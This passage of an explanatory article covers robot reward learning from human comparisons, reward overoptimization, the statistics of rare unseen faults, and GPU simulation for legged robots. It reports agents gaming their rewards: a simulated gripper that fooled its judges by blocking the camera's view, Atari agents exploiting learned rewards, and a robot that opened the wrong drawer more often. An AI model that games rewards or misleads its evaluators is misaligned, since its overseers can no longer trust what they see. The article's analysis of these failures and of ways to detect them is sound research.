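| ShadowHand: turn an object | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| AllegroHand: turn an object | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |
| Quadcopter: hover at a point | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |

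The language model's rewards beat PEBBLE on all five tasks without any human preferences. They already accounted for about 70% or more of ICPL's lead over PEBBLE on every task except Ant, where preferences mattered most. Most of the reduction in human feedback therefore comes from the language model's ability to write rewards.

The volunteers did worse than the scripted choices on four of the five tasks, with the same number of comparisons. They still beat the no-feedback scores on all five, but some gains were tiny, and Yu and colleagues count only three as improvements. Even on Ant, the volunteers' gain of 1.8 points was smaller than the standard deviation of the no-feedback scores (2.35).

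In one trial with the humanoid, the rewards improved even though the volunteer made mistakes. In the first round, the volunteer correctly rejected two policies that mostly spun around, but then chose a policy that scored 4.52 over one that scored 5.94, because the two robots ran in different directions and their speeds were hard to compare. The volunteer's later choices scored 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98. A scripted teacher can tell whether a robot dog is following random commands, but people couldn't tell from a video, so Yu and colleagues left that task out.

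### Is 49 against 15,000 a fair comparison?

ICPL tries many more policies than PEBBLE does. Yu and colleagues ran five experiments per task, each training 30 policies over five rounds, and took the highest score that any policy reached during training across all five experiments. ICPL's 12.04 is therefore the best of 150 training runs, whereas PEBBLE's 8.54 is the best of five. The no-feedback test also had 150 runs, which makes it the fairer comparison. Scripted preferences added 2.7 points over that test on Ant.

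PEBBLE may also have been at a disadvantage. Because episodes in these tasks vary in length, Yu and colleagues had the scripted teacher compare whole episodes instead of the short clips PEBBLE was designed for. More answers didn't reliably help PEBBLE. It scored higher on Ant with 1,500 answers (9.36) than with 15,000. The 1,500-answer result is the better comparison, and ICPL still beats it with about a thirtieth of the answers.

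The two methods also differ in what the judge compares. A PEBBLE judge compares two one-second clips from the middle of training. An ICPL judge compares videos of finished policies, which take longer to watch but carry more information. The ICPL judge sees only these 30 end results, and none of the training that produced them. Yu and colleagues do not report how long the 49 comparisons took.

All this extra training doesn't take much longer, because the algorithm that ICPL uses runs faster in this simulator. On the humanoid task, the most demanding one, ICPL needed 16.4 hours and PEBBLE with 49 answers needed 15.5. However, ICPL's volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds, and each experiment lasted two to three days. PEBBLE's judging took at most an hour of human time, but Lee and colleagues do not report how that hour was spread out.

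The best evidence for ICPL comes from making the humanoid jump like a real person, a task with no obvious reward formula. Most of the reward functions produced a poor imitation of a jump, in which the robot lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. A reward for leaving the ground would have favoured that movement. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped. For six rounds, the formula for the number of comparisons gives 59.

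Twenty other volunteers then compared this jump with the best of 180 candidates that the language model had produced without feedback, as chosen by a volunteer. Seventeen preferred the ICPL jump. If they had chosen at random, 17 or more would have picked it about once in 800 tries. Because all 20 saw the same two videos, the vote shows that this jump was better, but not how often ICPL would produce a better one.

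### Human judges and physical robots since 2025

PEBBLE and ICPL were tested only in simulation. Several later methods were also tested on physical robots, but often in separate experiments from the ones with human judges.

Cao and colleagues start from a rough reward that someone already has, such as the distance between a robot's hand and an object. They leave that reward alone and use comparisons to learn a correction:

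r̂(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰)

Here r⁰ is the rough reward and r′ is the learned correction. In one simulated test, the sign of the rough reward was reversed so that it favoured the wrong behaviour, and the correction still brought the arm to 100% success. The method also coped better with wrong answers. Starting from the distance-based reward, it succeeded in 98.8% of attempts in the button test when 10% of the answers were wrong, but in 46% when 15% were wrong.

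Five volunteers tested the method on a simulated arm that had to open a window. With a budget of 400 comparisons, the arm learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward for reference. Anyone who was unsure could choose the clip with the higher number, so the volunteers may have behaved more like a scripted teacher than people normally would.

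Cao and colleagues also tested policies on a real Franka arm, after training them in a simulator using only answers from a script. The script gave 50 answers every 5,000 steps, or about 8,000 by step 800,000. At that point the real arm picked up a block and brought it to a target in 95% of attempts, while with PEBBLE it never succeeded. This is strong evidence that the learned behaviour works outside the simulator, but these policies were trained without any of the volunteers' judgments.

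Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, tried to make the questions easier for people. Their program gives priority to pairs of clips in which the robot's hand clearly moves, in a different direction in each clip. It also rewards the policy for visiting places that appear often in preferred clips but that the policy has rarely reached. With 250 to 1,000 answers per task, the stronger version of SENIOR averaged 97% success on six simulated tasks, compared with 53% for PEBBLE. But all the answers came from a scripted teacher, for which every pair is equally easy, so the experiments show that these questions help the reward model but not whether people find them easier.

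SENIOR's tests on a real UR5 arm also show how much performance can drop outside the simulator. Ni and colleagues chose the best policy from several training runs for each method and tried it 20 times on each task. SENIOR opened a door in 100% of simulated attempts and 85% of real ones, and closed a box in 100% of simulated attempts and 60% of real ones. PEBBLE opened the door in 95% of simulated attempts but only 50% of real ones. Two methods that perform almost equally in simulation can differ widely on hardware, though with 20 attempts per task, a single attempt changes the success rate by 5 percentage points.

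Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, worked on legged robots and had the same concern about questions that people can't answer. A policy that changes gradually tends to produce similar clips, so the judge often can't say which is better. DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model and compares it with earlier policies, 10 questions at a time. A second network, the discriminator, learns from the questions that got no clear answer and predicts which pairs a person could decide. The policy's reward combines both networks:

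r = (1 − β)Rᴴ + βRᴰ

Rᴴ is the predicted human preference, and Rᴰ measures how easily a person could choose between the new policy and the earlier ones. Kadokawa and colleagues set β to 0.6, so ease of judging has a larger weight than the predicted preference. They report that DAPPER needed fewer questions than earlier methods, and they ran the learned policies on a real robot.

Asking fewer questions again requires more practice. With DAPPER's settings, each new policy trains for 300 × 128 × 128 steps, or about 4.9 million. That is nearly 500,000 steps per question, compared with at most 11,200 for the 2017 backflip. The trade makes sense when a simulator can run many robots at once, but it would be impractical if the practice had to happen on the real robot.

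Yu and colleagues describe a method by Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, also from 2025, in which a language model proposes settings for how a four-legged robot should move and people rank the results. As in ICPL, people choose among plausible behaviours from the start, without first having to teach the robot basic movement.

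## A gripper that fooled its judges: what a small judged share can miss

In the project that produced the 2017 backflip, researchers also tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. People compared video clips of the hand, as they had for Hopper. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

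OpenAI published a short video of the hand but no figures, so we know from this case that this can happen but not how often. The likely cause is that a flat image hides distance, so a clip looks better when the hand overlaps the object than when it is off to the side. People choose the overlap, the reward model learns to reward it, and training moves the policy towards the easiest way of producing it. Holding a hand in front of a camera is easier than closing fingers around an object, so the policy could learn to do this without any notion of a judge or of deception.

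Three things can go wrong when people judge a sample of the behaviour and a reward model scores the rest:

- A misled judge sees the behaviour and thinks it is good when it isn't.
- An unseen fault occurs during practice but never in a clip that the judge watches.
- A wrong extrapolation happens when the judge's answers are sound but the reward model gives new behaviour the wrong score.

The gripper misled its judges. Someone who watched all of its practice through the same camera would have made the same mistake, so judging more of the practice would not have helped.

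### Mistakes that more answers do not correct

Random mistakes by judges do less harm. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games, using the 2017 method and recordings of an expert player. Their hired judges got 5% to 10% of comparisons wrong. Adding random mistakes at those rates to a scripted teacher's answers made little difference in most games, but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare.

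The gripper's judges kept making the same mistake, so their errors did not cancel out, as random ones partly do. A thousand more answers would only have trained the reward model to fit the illusion more closely.

People can also see a clip clearly and still reward the wrong behavior. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. With the reward model trained on their answers, the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalized deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

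Some faults don't show on video. The usual reward for simulated robots includes a penalty for strong motor forces. Christiano and colleagues removed it from their tests because a judge can't see forces. That made the tests fair, but a robot trained this way could strain its motors in every clip without losing a comparison. White lines would not help a judge see the strain. Each remedy of this kind corrects only one illusion, and somebody has to notice that illusion first.

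### The odds of missing a rare fault

Now suppose that the judge recognises a fault whenever it appears. Unlike the one-legged Walker's idle leg, a rare fault may not appear in any of the clips that the judge happens to see. If a share p of all clips contain the fault and the judge sees n clips chosen at random, the chance that none of them contains it is

P(unseen) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The backflip judge saw 1,800 clips. The 70 hours of practice would fill 168,000 clips of 1.5 seconds each. The table also gives the odds for 100 clips, the number in PEBBLE's 50 comparisons.

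| Clips with the fault | Faulty clips in 70 hours | Chance that 1,800 random clips miss it | Chance that 100 random clips miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,680 | almost 0 | 0.366 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 168 | 0.165 | 0.905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 17 | 0.835 | 0.990 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 or 2 | 0.982 | 0.999 |

A fault in one clip of 10,000 would turn up about 17 times during the practice, and the judge would probably never see it.

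Doctors face the same problem when an operation has not yet caused any complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a formula that they credit to Hanley and that statisticians call the rule of three. To derive it, find the fault rate at which n clean clips in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

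Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If n random clips contain no fault, we can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/n. The approximation is good when n is above 30. For 100 clean clips, the limit is 3%. For 1,800, it is 1 in 600, so the 70 hours could still contain up to 280 faulty clips, or 7 minutes of faulty behaviour.

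The limit on the fault rate depends on the number of clips judged, not on the share judged. A judge who sees 1,800 random clips learns as much about the fault rate from 7,000 hours of practice as from 70. But at the same rate, the longer practice contains a hundred times as many faults, and lowering the limit takes a lot of judging time. To get it below 1 in 10,000, the judge needs to see 30,000 clips without a fault. That takes 15,000 comparisons, or nearly 17 hours at 4 seconds each.

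*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that zero detected events do not prove a treatment harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. Likewise, if the judge notices a fault only a fraction q of the times it appears, the limit becomes 3/(nq). With q = ½, 1,800 clean-looking clips give a limit of 1 in 300. For the gripper, q was close to zero until the white lines were added, so no number of clean-looking clips would have set a useful limit.

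### Why real comparisons give less assurance

The rule of three requires independent events, only two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook. Training from comparisons violates all three conditions.

Many clips come from the same stretch of practice, and the 2017 program picked pairs on which its three reward models disagreed, so the clips are not independent random draws. The judge decides only which clip is better, not whether either has a fault, so the answer doesn't reveal a fault that both clips contain.

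The probability also changes as training changes the policy. A fault that earns reward becomes more common, so it may be absent in the first hour and widespread by the last.

The problem is worse because the questions were concentrated early in training. If the backflip judge kept to the schedule for the robot tasks, the last tenth of training supplied only about 33 to 48 of the 900 comparisons, or 66 to 95 clips. Even if those clips had been chosen at random and free of faults, they would have ruled out only fault rates above about 3% to 5% in the nearly finished policy. The 1-in-600 figure applies mostly to earlier versions of the policy, which nobody intended to use.

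A separate test after training would give a much better limit. It would require recording the finished policy, choosing clips at random from separate runs and asking the judge directly about faults.

### When sound answers produce a bad reward

A reward model can extrapolate wrongly even when the judge is perfect, as happened with the Pong agent that rallied forever. A scripted teacher had answered 5,000 questions about clips from the start of training and none after that, and in some runs the agent learned only to avoid losing points. A beginner at Pong loses most points and rarely wins one, so the early clips presumably gave the reward model many examples of losing points and very few of scoring them.

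Ibarz and colleagues also froze the finished reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent was not significantly better in any game, although a finished reward model might be expected to make learning easier than one that is still changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed.

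The reward models had been good enough for the agents trained alongside them. A new agent played the game differently and found behaviour that nobody had judged. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that timing was part of the weakness. Their reward models matched the game score well over long stretches but less well over a second or two, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment.

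In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of failure in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the large one.

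They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the new policy's outputs have moved from the original policy's. One way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. For that method, true quality followed

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d)

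Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. In the first formula, the slope α − 2βd reaches zero at d = α/2β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4, while the predicted reward is still rising. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence to improve quality, and also more to reduce it.

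Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak and reduced the decline that followed. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. That figure comes from language tasks and can't be applied to Hopper, which learned from 900. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, so their formulas can't be used to calculate how much judging is enough.

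They also cite the robot hand as an example of judges being fooled, which their experiment leaves out. The experiment defined the large reward model's score as the truth, so that score could not be wrong.

### What the 2026 studies add

The rise and fall also appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes language models trained on scores from written marking criteria. On a set of medical questions outside the training data, true quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the score that stood in for it kept rising to 72%.

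A flawed reward doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the top-scoring one can't systematically lower quality. An error does harm when it favours behaviour that optimization can increase.

In the most worrying new result, a robot succeeded more often but also opened the wrong drawer more often. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. The share of attempts in which the robot failed but opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points,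 from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

The reward model, Robometer, could barely tell successes from wrong-drawer failures, but neither the success rate nor Robometer's overall accuracy revealed this. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, close to chance. The overall figure was higher because about five in six failures were clumsy attempts that got nowhere, which Robometer recognised easily.

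Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximizes reward but charges a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original policy, the best possible policy changes the probability of each attempt τ according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward(τ)/β)

Gentle optimization makes any outcome more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so both outcomes become more common, even though wrong-drawer failures score slightly lower than successes, and clumsy failures become rarer. As a rough illustration, if every attempt received its group's average reward and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%.

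The fault carried over to a real Franka arm. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record of success.

### Asking throughout training

The usual remedy for wrong extrapolation is to keep asking the judge, who can then mark down a loophole once it appears in the clips. There is good evidence for this from Atari, where Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model. When the judging continued, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the answers contained mistakes, but later answers corrected this. Their human judges answered about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps, so the agent could still exploit a loophole for some time.

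Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what fresh answers are worth. If researchers retrain the reward model k times over the same total distance d, true quality should gain

β × d × log k

Each doubling of k adds the same amount, about 0.69βd, so the second round adds as much as the third and fourth together. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining on new human feedback slows the decline but helps less with each round.

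Continuing to collect human comparisons during training gives judges some chance of seeing new faults, if those faults are common, but it doesn't help when what they see misleads them. OpenAI's system collected comparisons throughout training, and the gripper still learned to fool its judges.

Choosing the most uncertain questions has not reliably helped in practice, though in principle it should find unseen faults and wrong extrapolations sooner. The 2017 version had mixed results, as described earlier. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing clips by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random and slowed the reward model's updates, so they dropped it.

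Disagreement between reward models also reveals only where they are uncertain, and models that learned from the same answers can all be wrong with high confidence. The gripper's reward models would likely have agreed that an overlapping hand was good. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a language-model case in which the reward model had learned to give apologies high scores, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. The paper proposes giving the reward model information about the policy's internal state, so that its scores adapt as the policy changes.

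### Looking for failures on purpose

Random clips are an inefficient way to find a rare fault, so another approach is to search for it deliberately. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) did this with a simulated humanoid whose only task was to stay on its feet. After 300,000 episodes of training, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes to be 95% sure of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the whole training run.

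Earlier versions of the policy had fallen much more often, so Uesato and colleagues used records from training to train a network, f(x), to predict the chance of a fall from starting position x. The search draws many starting positions at random, runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeats until the humanoid falls.

This took 33 episodes for the median policy of five, compared with 110,000 for random testing. Across the five, it typically took about 3,100 times fewer episodes. The time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network. In a simulated driving task, where failures were more common, it took 198 times fewer episodes. A simpler search, which replays the starting positions that caused falls in training, often worked well too. But it found nothing for one humanoid, because the policy had learned to cope with those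 positions.

A search that concentrates on dangerous positions makes the policy look worse than it is. Weighting each failure corrects for this. The weight is how often the failure's starting position occurs naturally, divided by how often the search picks it. Suppose one position in 1,000 is dangerous and always leads to a fall, and the search picks dangerous positions half the time. Half the runs end in a fall, each with a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, which matches the true rate. With this method, 15,000 episodes were enough to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95% reliability, whereas random testing needed 510,000. Developers of self-driving cars need the same kind of estimate for crashes.

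The search deals with unseen faults but assumes that the other two problems are solved. A program can detect that a humanoid has fallen by checking the height of its head, but it can't detect that a backflip is clumsy. A person could easily judge 33 episodes, but the network also needs many labelled failures, and those came from the same automatic check. The method also depends on early policies failing in ways related to the final policy's failures, so it would help little with a loophole that the policy finds only late in training, as happened with the new Atari agents.

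Luo and colleagues test for wrong extrapolations before training begins. The original policy makes 120 to 512 attempts, someone labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and the reward model scores them all. If wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace, the test predicts that training will make them more common. The predictions were correct in all nine studies, and seven were made before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy, and the test identified one of three arrangements as risky. The rate of stacking the decoy rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The nine studies cover only two tasks, and the person labeling the attempts has to know which kind of failure to label.

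Labelling one batch is a reasonable job for a human judge, compared with labelling the 5,040 attempts in each training run. The remedy needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, redraws the images and gives them to Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward, because that drawer has not moved in the new images. On the real arm, policies trained this way succeeded about as often as those trained with the unmodified reward, but opened the wrong drawer less than half as often, in 10.8% of trials.

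## A humanoid robot that learns to walk in 15 minutes of training

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoid robots to walk over rough ground while random pushes knocked them off balance. Training took 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and the policies also ran on real robots.

A program calculated the reward from a formula at every step, so nobody had to compare clips and the judging time was zero. People still had to write the formula, make the simulator realistic enough, and correct both after tests on the real robot.

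### Why graphics processors are fast

Robot simulators used to run mainly on the central processor, which has a few powerful cores. If each copy of the simulation gets its own thread, a 64-core processor can run up to 128 copies. The policy's neural network runs on a graphics processor, which does the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once. At every step, the program had to send observations and rewards to the graphics processor and bring the chosen actions back. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) reports that these transfers can take up to 50 times as long as the graphics processor's own calculation.

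*Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) described a simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA that removed the transfers by keeping the physics, observations, rewards and learning on the graphics processor. The processor's memory holds the state of every copy in large tables, so the program can update thousands of robots together.

The table converts three speeds measured during training into simulated time, on the assumption that each step lasts as long as one decision by the policy. That is 1/60 of a second for Ant and the robot hand, and 1/50 of a second for ANYmal, a real four-legged robot. The ANYmal figures are minimums because training took slightly less than the 20 minutes used in the calculation.

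| Simulated robot | Copies | Steps per second | Simulated seconds per second | Real-time factor of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,096 | 540,000 | 9,000 | 2.2 |
| ANYmal on rough ground | 4,096 | 123,000 | 2,460 | 0.6 |
| Shadow Hand turning a cube | 16,384 | 150,000 | 2,500 | 0.15 |

Each simulated hand moves at about a seventh of real speed, yet together the hands collect almost 42 minutes of experience every second.

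OpenAI had earlier trained the same kind of hand on 384 machines with 16 cores each, plus eight graphics processors. That took 30 hours for a policy without memory and 17 hours for one with memory. Makoviychuk and colleagues reached similar results in about 1 hour and 6 hours, respectively, on one graphics processor. They used far less equipment, but while training was about thirty times faster without memory, it was less than three times faster with it. NVIDIA was testing its own product, on a newer processor than OpenAI had used.

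Rudin and colleagues used Isaac Gym to train ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. Earlier learned controllers for four-legged robots had needed 12 to 120 hours of training. The new policy went through 1,500 updates, each based on 98,304 steps. This adds up to 819 hours of simulated experience, nearly 12 times the practice behind the 2017 backflip, but only 12 minutes for each of the 4,096 robots.

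More copies don't always help, because of how the learning algorithm uses their data. Rudin and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that collects a new batch of practice for each update:

batch size = copies × steps per copy

With 4,096 robots, a batch of 98,304 time steps contains 24 from each robot, or about half a second of walking. With 16,384 robots, the same batch would contain 6 from each, or 0.12 seconds, which is often too short to show whether a badly placed foot leads to a fall. Performance dropped sharply when there were too many robots. A larger batch allows more robots before performance drops but takes longer to process, so 2,048 to 4,096 robots gave the best compromise for this task.

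### What a headline speed leaves out

NVIDIA has since replaced Isaac Gym with *Isaac Lab* (2025). *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites a speed of over 900,000 frames a second, including learning, for one Isaac Lab task on eight graphics processors, or roughly 112,000 for each processor. Isaac Gym's 150,000 in 2021 was for a different hand task, so the lower Isaac Lab figure doesn't show that simulators have become slower.

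According to the survey, such comparisons fail because a speed means little without the number of copies, the processor, the length of each physics step and the effort spent on solving the physics accurately. Readers also need to know whether the measurement includes drawing images and updating the policy. Of 47 papers that named a GPU simulator, 19 did not give the number of copies.

Every contact between two objects needs extra calculation, so Rudin and colleagues enabled collisions only for ANYmal's feet, shanks, knees and main body. Even then, the robots were crowded together and fell often in the first minutes of training, and simulation took about twice as long as it did at the end.

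Liquids and cloth are harder still. *Alloy* (2026) describes a simulator that handles several kinds of material. Running 64 copies instead of 1 multiplied its total speed by about 39 for a robot arm, 20 for a cotton sheet and 13 for pouring liquid. The developers measured each speed once, on an early version. In *CRESSim-Neo*, the surgical simulator described earlier, physics took up most of the training time on the heavier tasks, so a faster learning algorithm would save little time on them.

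Rendering camera images also slows simulation. Alloy's developers rendered depth images, which record distances instead of colours, for 1,024 copies of a robot arm. In the slowest of three settings, with the physics switched off, they rendered about 4,100 images a second, or four for each robot. Many walking policies avoid this slowdown by using joint angles and motion sensors instead of images. *GS-Playground* (2026) describes rendering realistic images quickly as a remaining bottleneck, because developers of existing simulators have generally put physics speed first.

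Fast simulators also differ in accuracy. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rolled a steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 cubes, 16 times in the real world and 16 times in each of seven simulators. They matched simulated cubes to real ones and measured the average distance between their final positions. The most accurate simulator, ManiSkill, was off by 2.5 centimetres, and the next by 4.0.

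Several simulators also gave different results from identical starting positions, both between runs and between copies in the same run. Running thousands of calculations in parallel can introduce tiny rounding differences, which a collision can magnify. An engineer may therefore be unable to replay a rare fall exactly.

### How the 15-minute recipe works

Seo and colleagues replaced PPO with FastSAC and FastTD3, two algorithms that reuse data from earlier practice. FastSAC is a version of soft actor-critic, the algorithm used in PEBBLE, adapted for training with thousands of simulated copies of the robot. Reusing data helps most when the simulator is the slowest part of training, as it often is on rough ground.

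FastSAC trains two networks to estimate Q, the expected total reward. For each stored step, it calculates a target for both:

target = r + γ × [(Q₁ + Q₂) ÷ 2 − α log π(a′ | s′)]

Here r is the reward for the step, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the two networks' estimates for the next action a′ in the next state s′. The last term gives a bonus for unlikely actions, which keeps the robot trying new movements, and α sets the size of the bonus. FastTD3 explores more simply, by adding random noise to the actions.

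Many versions of soft actor-critic use the smaller of the two estimates to avoid overestimation. If the estimates are 10 and 6, those versions use 6, whereas FastSAC uses the average, 8. Seo and colleagues found that averaging worked better. They also had to adjust the amount of exploration and rescale the values inside the networks, because an earlier version of FastSAC was unstable.

Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion about which kind of algorithm to use. In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, they trained single policies to do up to 50 tasks with a robot arm, and PPO did much better than soft actor-critic. The disagreement may come from the tuning or from the tasks, since Seo and colleagues trained a separate policy for each robot. Their comparison shows that a carefully tuned FastSAC can beat PPO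 at humanoid walking, but not that reusing old practice is always faster.

The reward is also unusually short. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Booster Gym*, used 22 terms to train the Booster T1, one of the two humanoids in the 15-minute experiments. Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten for both the T1 and the Unitree G1. Their reward encourages the robot to:

- match the commanded speed and turning rate
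- lift its feet to a suitable height
- stay close to a normal standing pose
- keep its feet parallel and uncrossed
- stay up and hold its torso upright
- avoid abrupt changes in its actions

Matching the commanded speed is what makes the robot walk. Rudin and colleagues give a typical formula for this kind of term:

speed reward = exp(−error² ÷ 0.25)

A robot moving at exactly the commanded speed earns 1. If it is off by half a metre per second, it earns e⁻¹, or 0.37. A robot that stands still when told to walk at one metre per second earns 0.02.

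The penalties start small and grow as the robots learn to stay upright for longer. If the full penalties applied from the start, an untrained robot might lose more for moving clumsily than it gained by trying to walk.

Reward functions with fewer terms are much easier to tune. Trying two values for each of 22 weights would mean testing 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations, while nine weights would need only 512. Nobody tests every combination, but the difference shows why Seo and colleagues could search for good settings quickly.

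### Training for a robot whose properties nobody knows exactly

Domain randomization is a common way to deal with the reality gap. It varies the simulator's physical properties during training so that the policy tolerates errors in them. If ξ is one set of properties and R(π, ξ) is the total reward that policy π earns with them, training maximizes

J(π) = the average of R(π, ξ) over the chosen range of ξ

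The engineers hope the real robot falls within that range. Running thousands of copies makes this practical, because each copy can have slightly different physics. Seo and colleagues varied six things for their walking policies.

A foot that grips in the simulator may slip on a real floor, so Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated ANYmal a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25.

**Mass and centre of mass.** A real robot rarely matches its computer model exactly. Seo and colleagues varied the mass of both humanoids, but the centre of mass only for the G1. When mass, centre of mass and resistance to rotation change, they have to stay physically consistent with one another. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a training framework built on a graphics-processor version of MuJoCo, provides a method for this.

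**Motor gains.** The policy usually chooses a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller turns it into a turning force:

torque = kₚ × (target angle − current angle) − k_d × joint speed

The gain kₚ sets how strongly the motor corrects an error, and k_d sets how much it resists movement. If a joint is at rest 0.1 radians short of its target and kₚ is 50, the torque is 5 newton-metres. If the real motor behaves as though kₚ were 40, the torque is only 4, and the leg moves less than it did when the policy was trained in simulation.

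Wang and colleagues measured a delay of 9 to 12 milliseconds between sending a command to the T1 and the joint starting to move. They trained with delays of 0 to 20 milliseconds. Their policy makes a decision every 20 milliseconds, so during training a command could arrive as late as the next decision.

Seo and colleagues normally pushed the robots every 5 to 10 seconds, and every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. The pushes teach the robots to recover from disturbances in general, including some that the simulator doesn't model.

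The drawback is that one policy has to cope with the whole range. Suppose a fast gait earns 10 points when friction is above 0.8 but makes the robot fall and earns nothing below that, while a careful gait earns 7 points everywhere. If friction varies evenly between 0.6 and 1.0, the fast gait averages 5 points and the careful gait 7. Training will favour the careful gait, even if the real robot only walks on high-friction carpet. Wang and colleagues warn that excessive randomization can make policies too conservative.

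It also makes learning harder, because the robot has to find movements that work under many conditions. Seo and colleagues write that randomization and rough ground had lengthened humanoid training to several hours again. In their harder version, where the robot is often pushed, PPO struggled, while FastSAC and FastTD3 still learned quickly.

### What happened on the real robots

Seo and colleagues ran their policies on a real G1 and a real T1. The G1 danced for more than two minutes and lifted a box, but the policies for those tasks are not examples of the 15-minute walking recipe. They learned to imitate recorded human movements, using 16,384 simulated copies on four graphics processors.

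Seo and colleagues give no success rates for either robot, so their demonstrations show that the policies can work outside the simulator, but not how often the robots fall. Wang and colleagues also rely on demonstrations, in which the T1 walks on grass and a 10-degree slope and recovers after a 10-kilogram ball hits it. They also measured the real robot's joint movements, which fell within the variation among ten randomized simulated robots.

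Rudin and colleagues reported success rates only from simulation, where ANYmal climbed 20-centimetre stairs almost every time. On the real robot, errors in the map of the ground caused trouble at high speed, so they limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second, compared with 0.75 in the simulated tests.

The best measurements of transfer from simulation to a real robot come from *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 using 8,192 simulated copies of the robot and 250 million steps of practice. This took about 11 minutes on a consumer graphics card, including 3 minutes to prepare the program. They then tested each policy ten times on the real robot, alternating between policies so that a gradual change in the surface wouldn't favour one of them.

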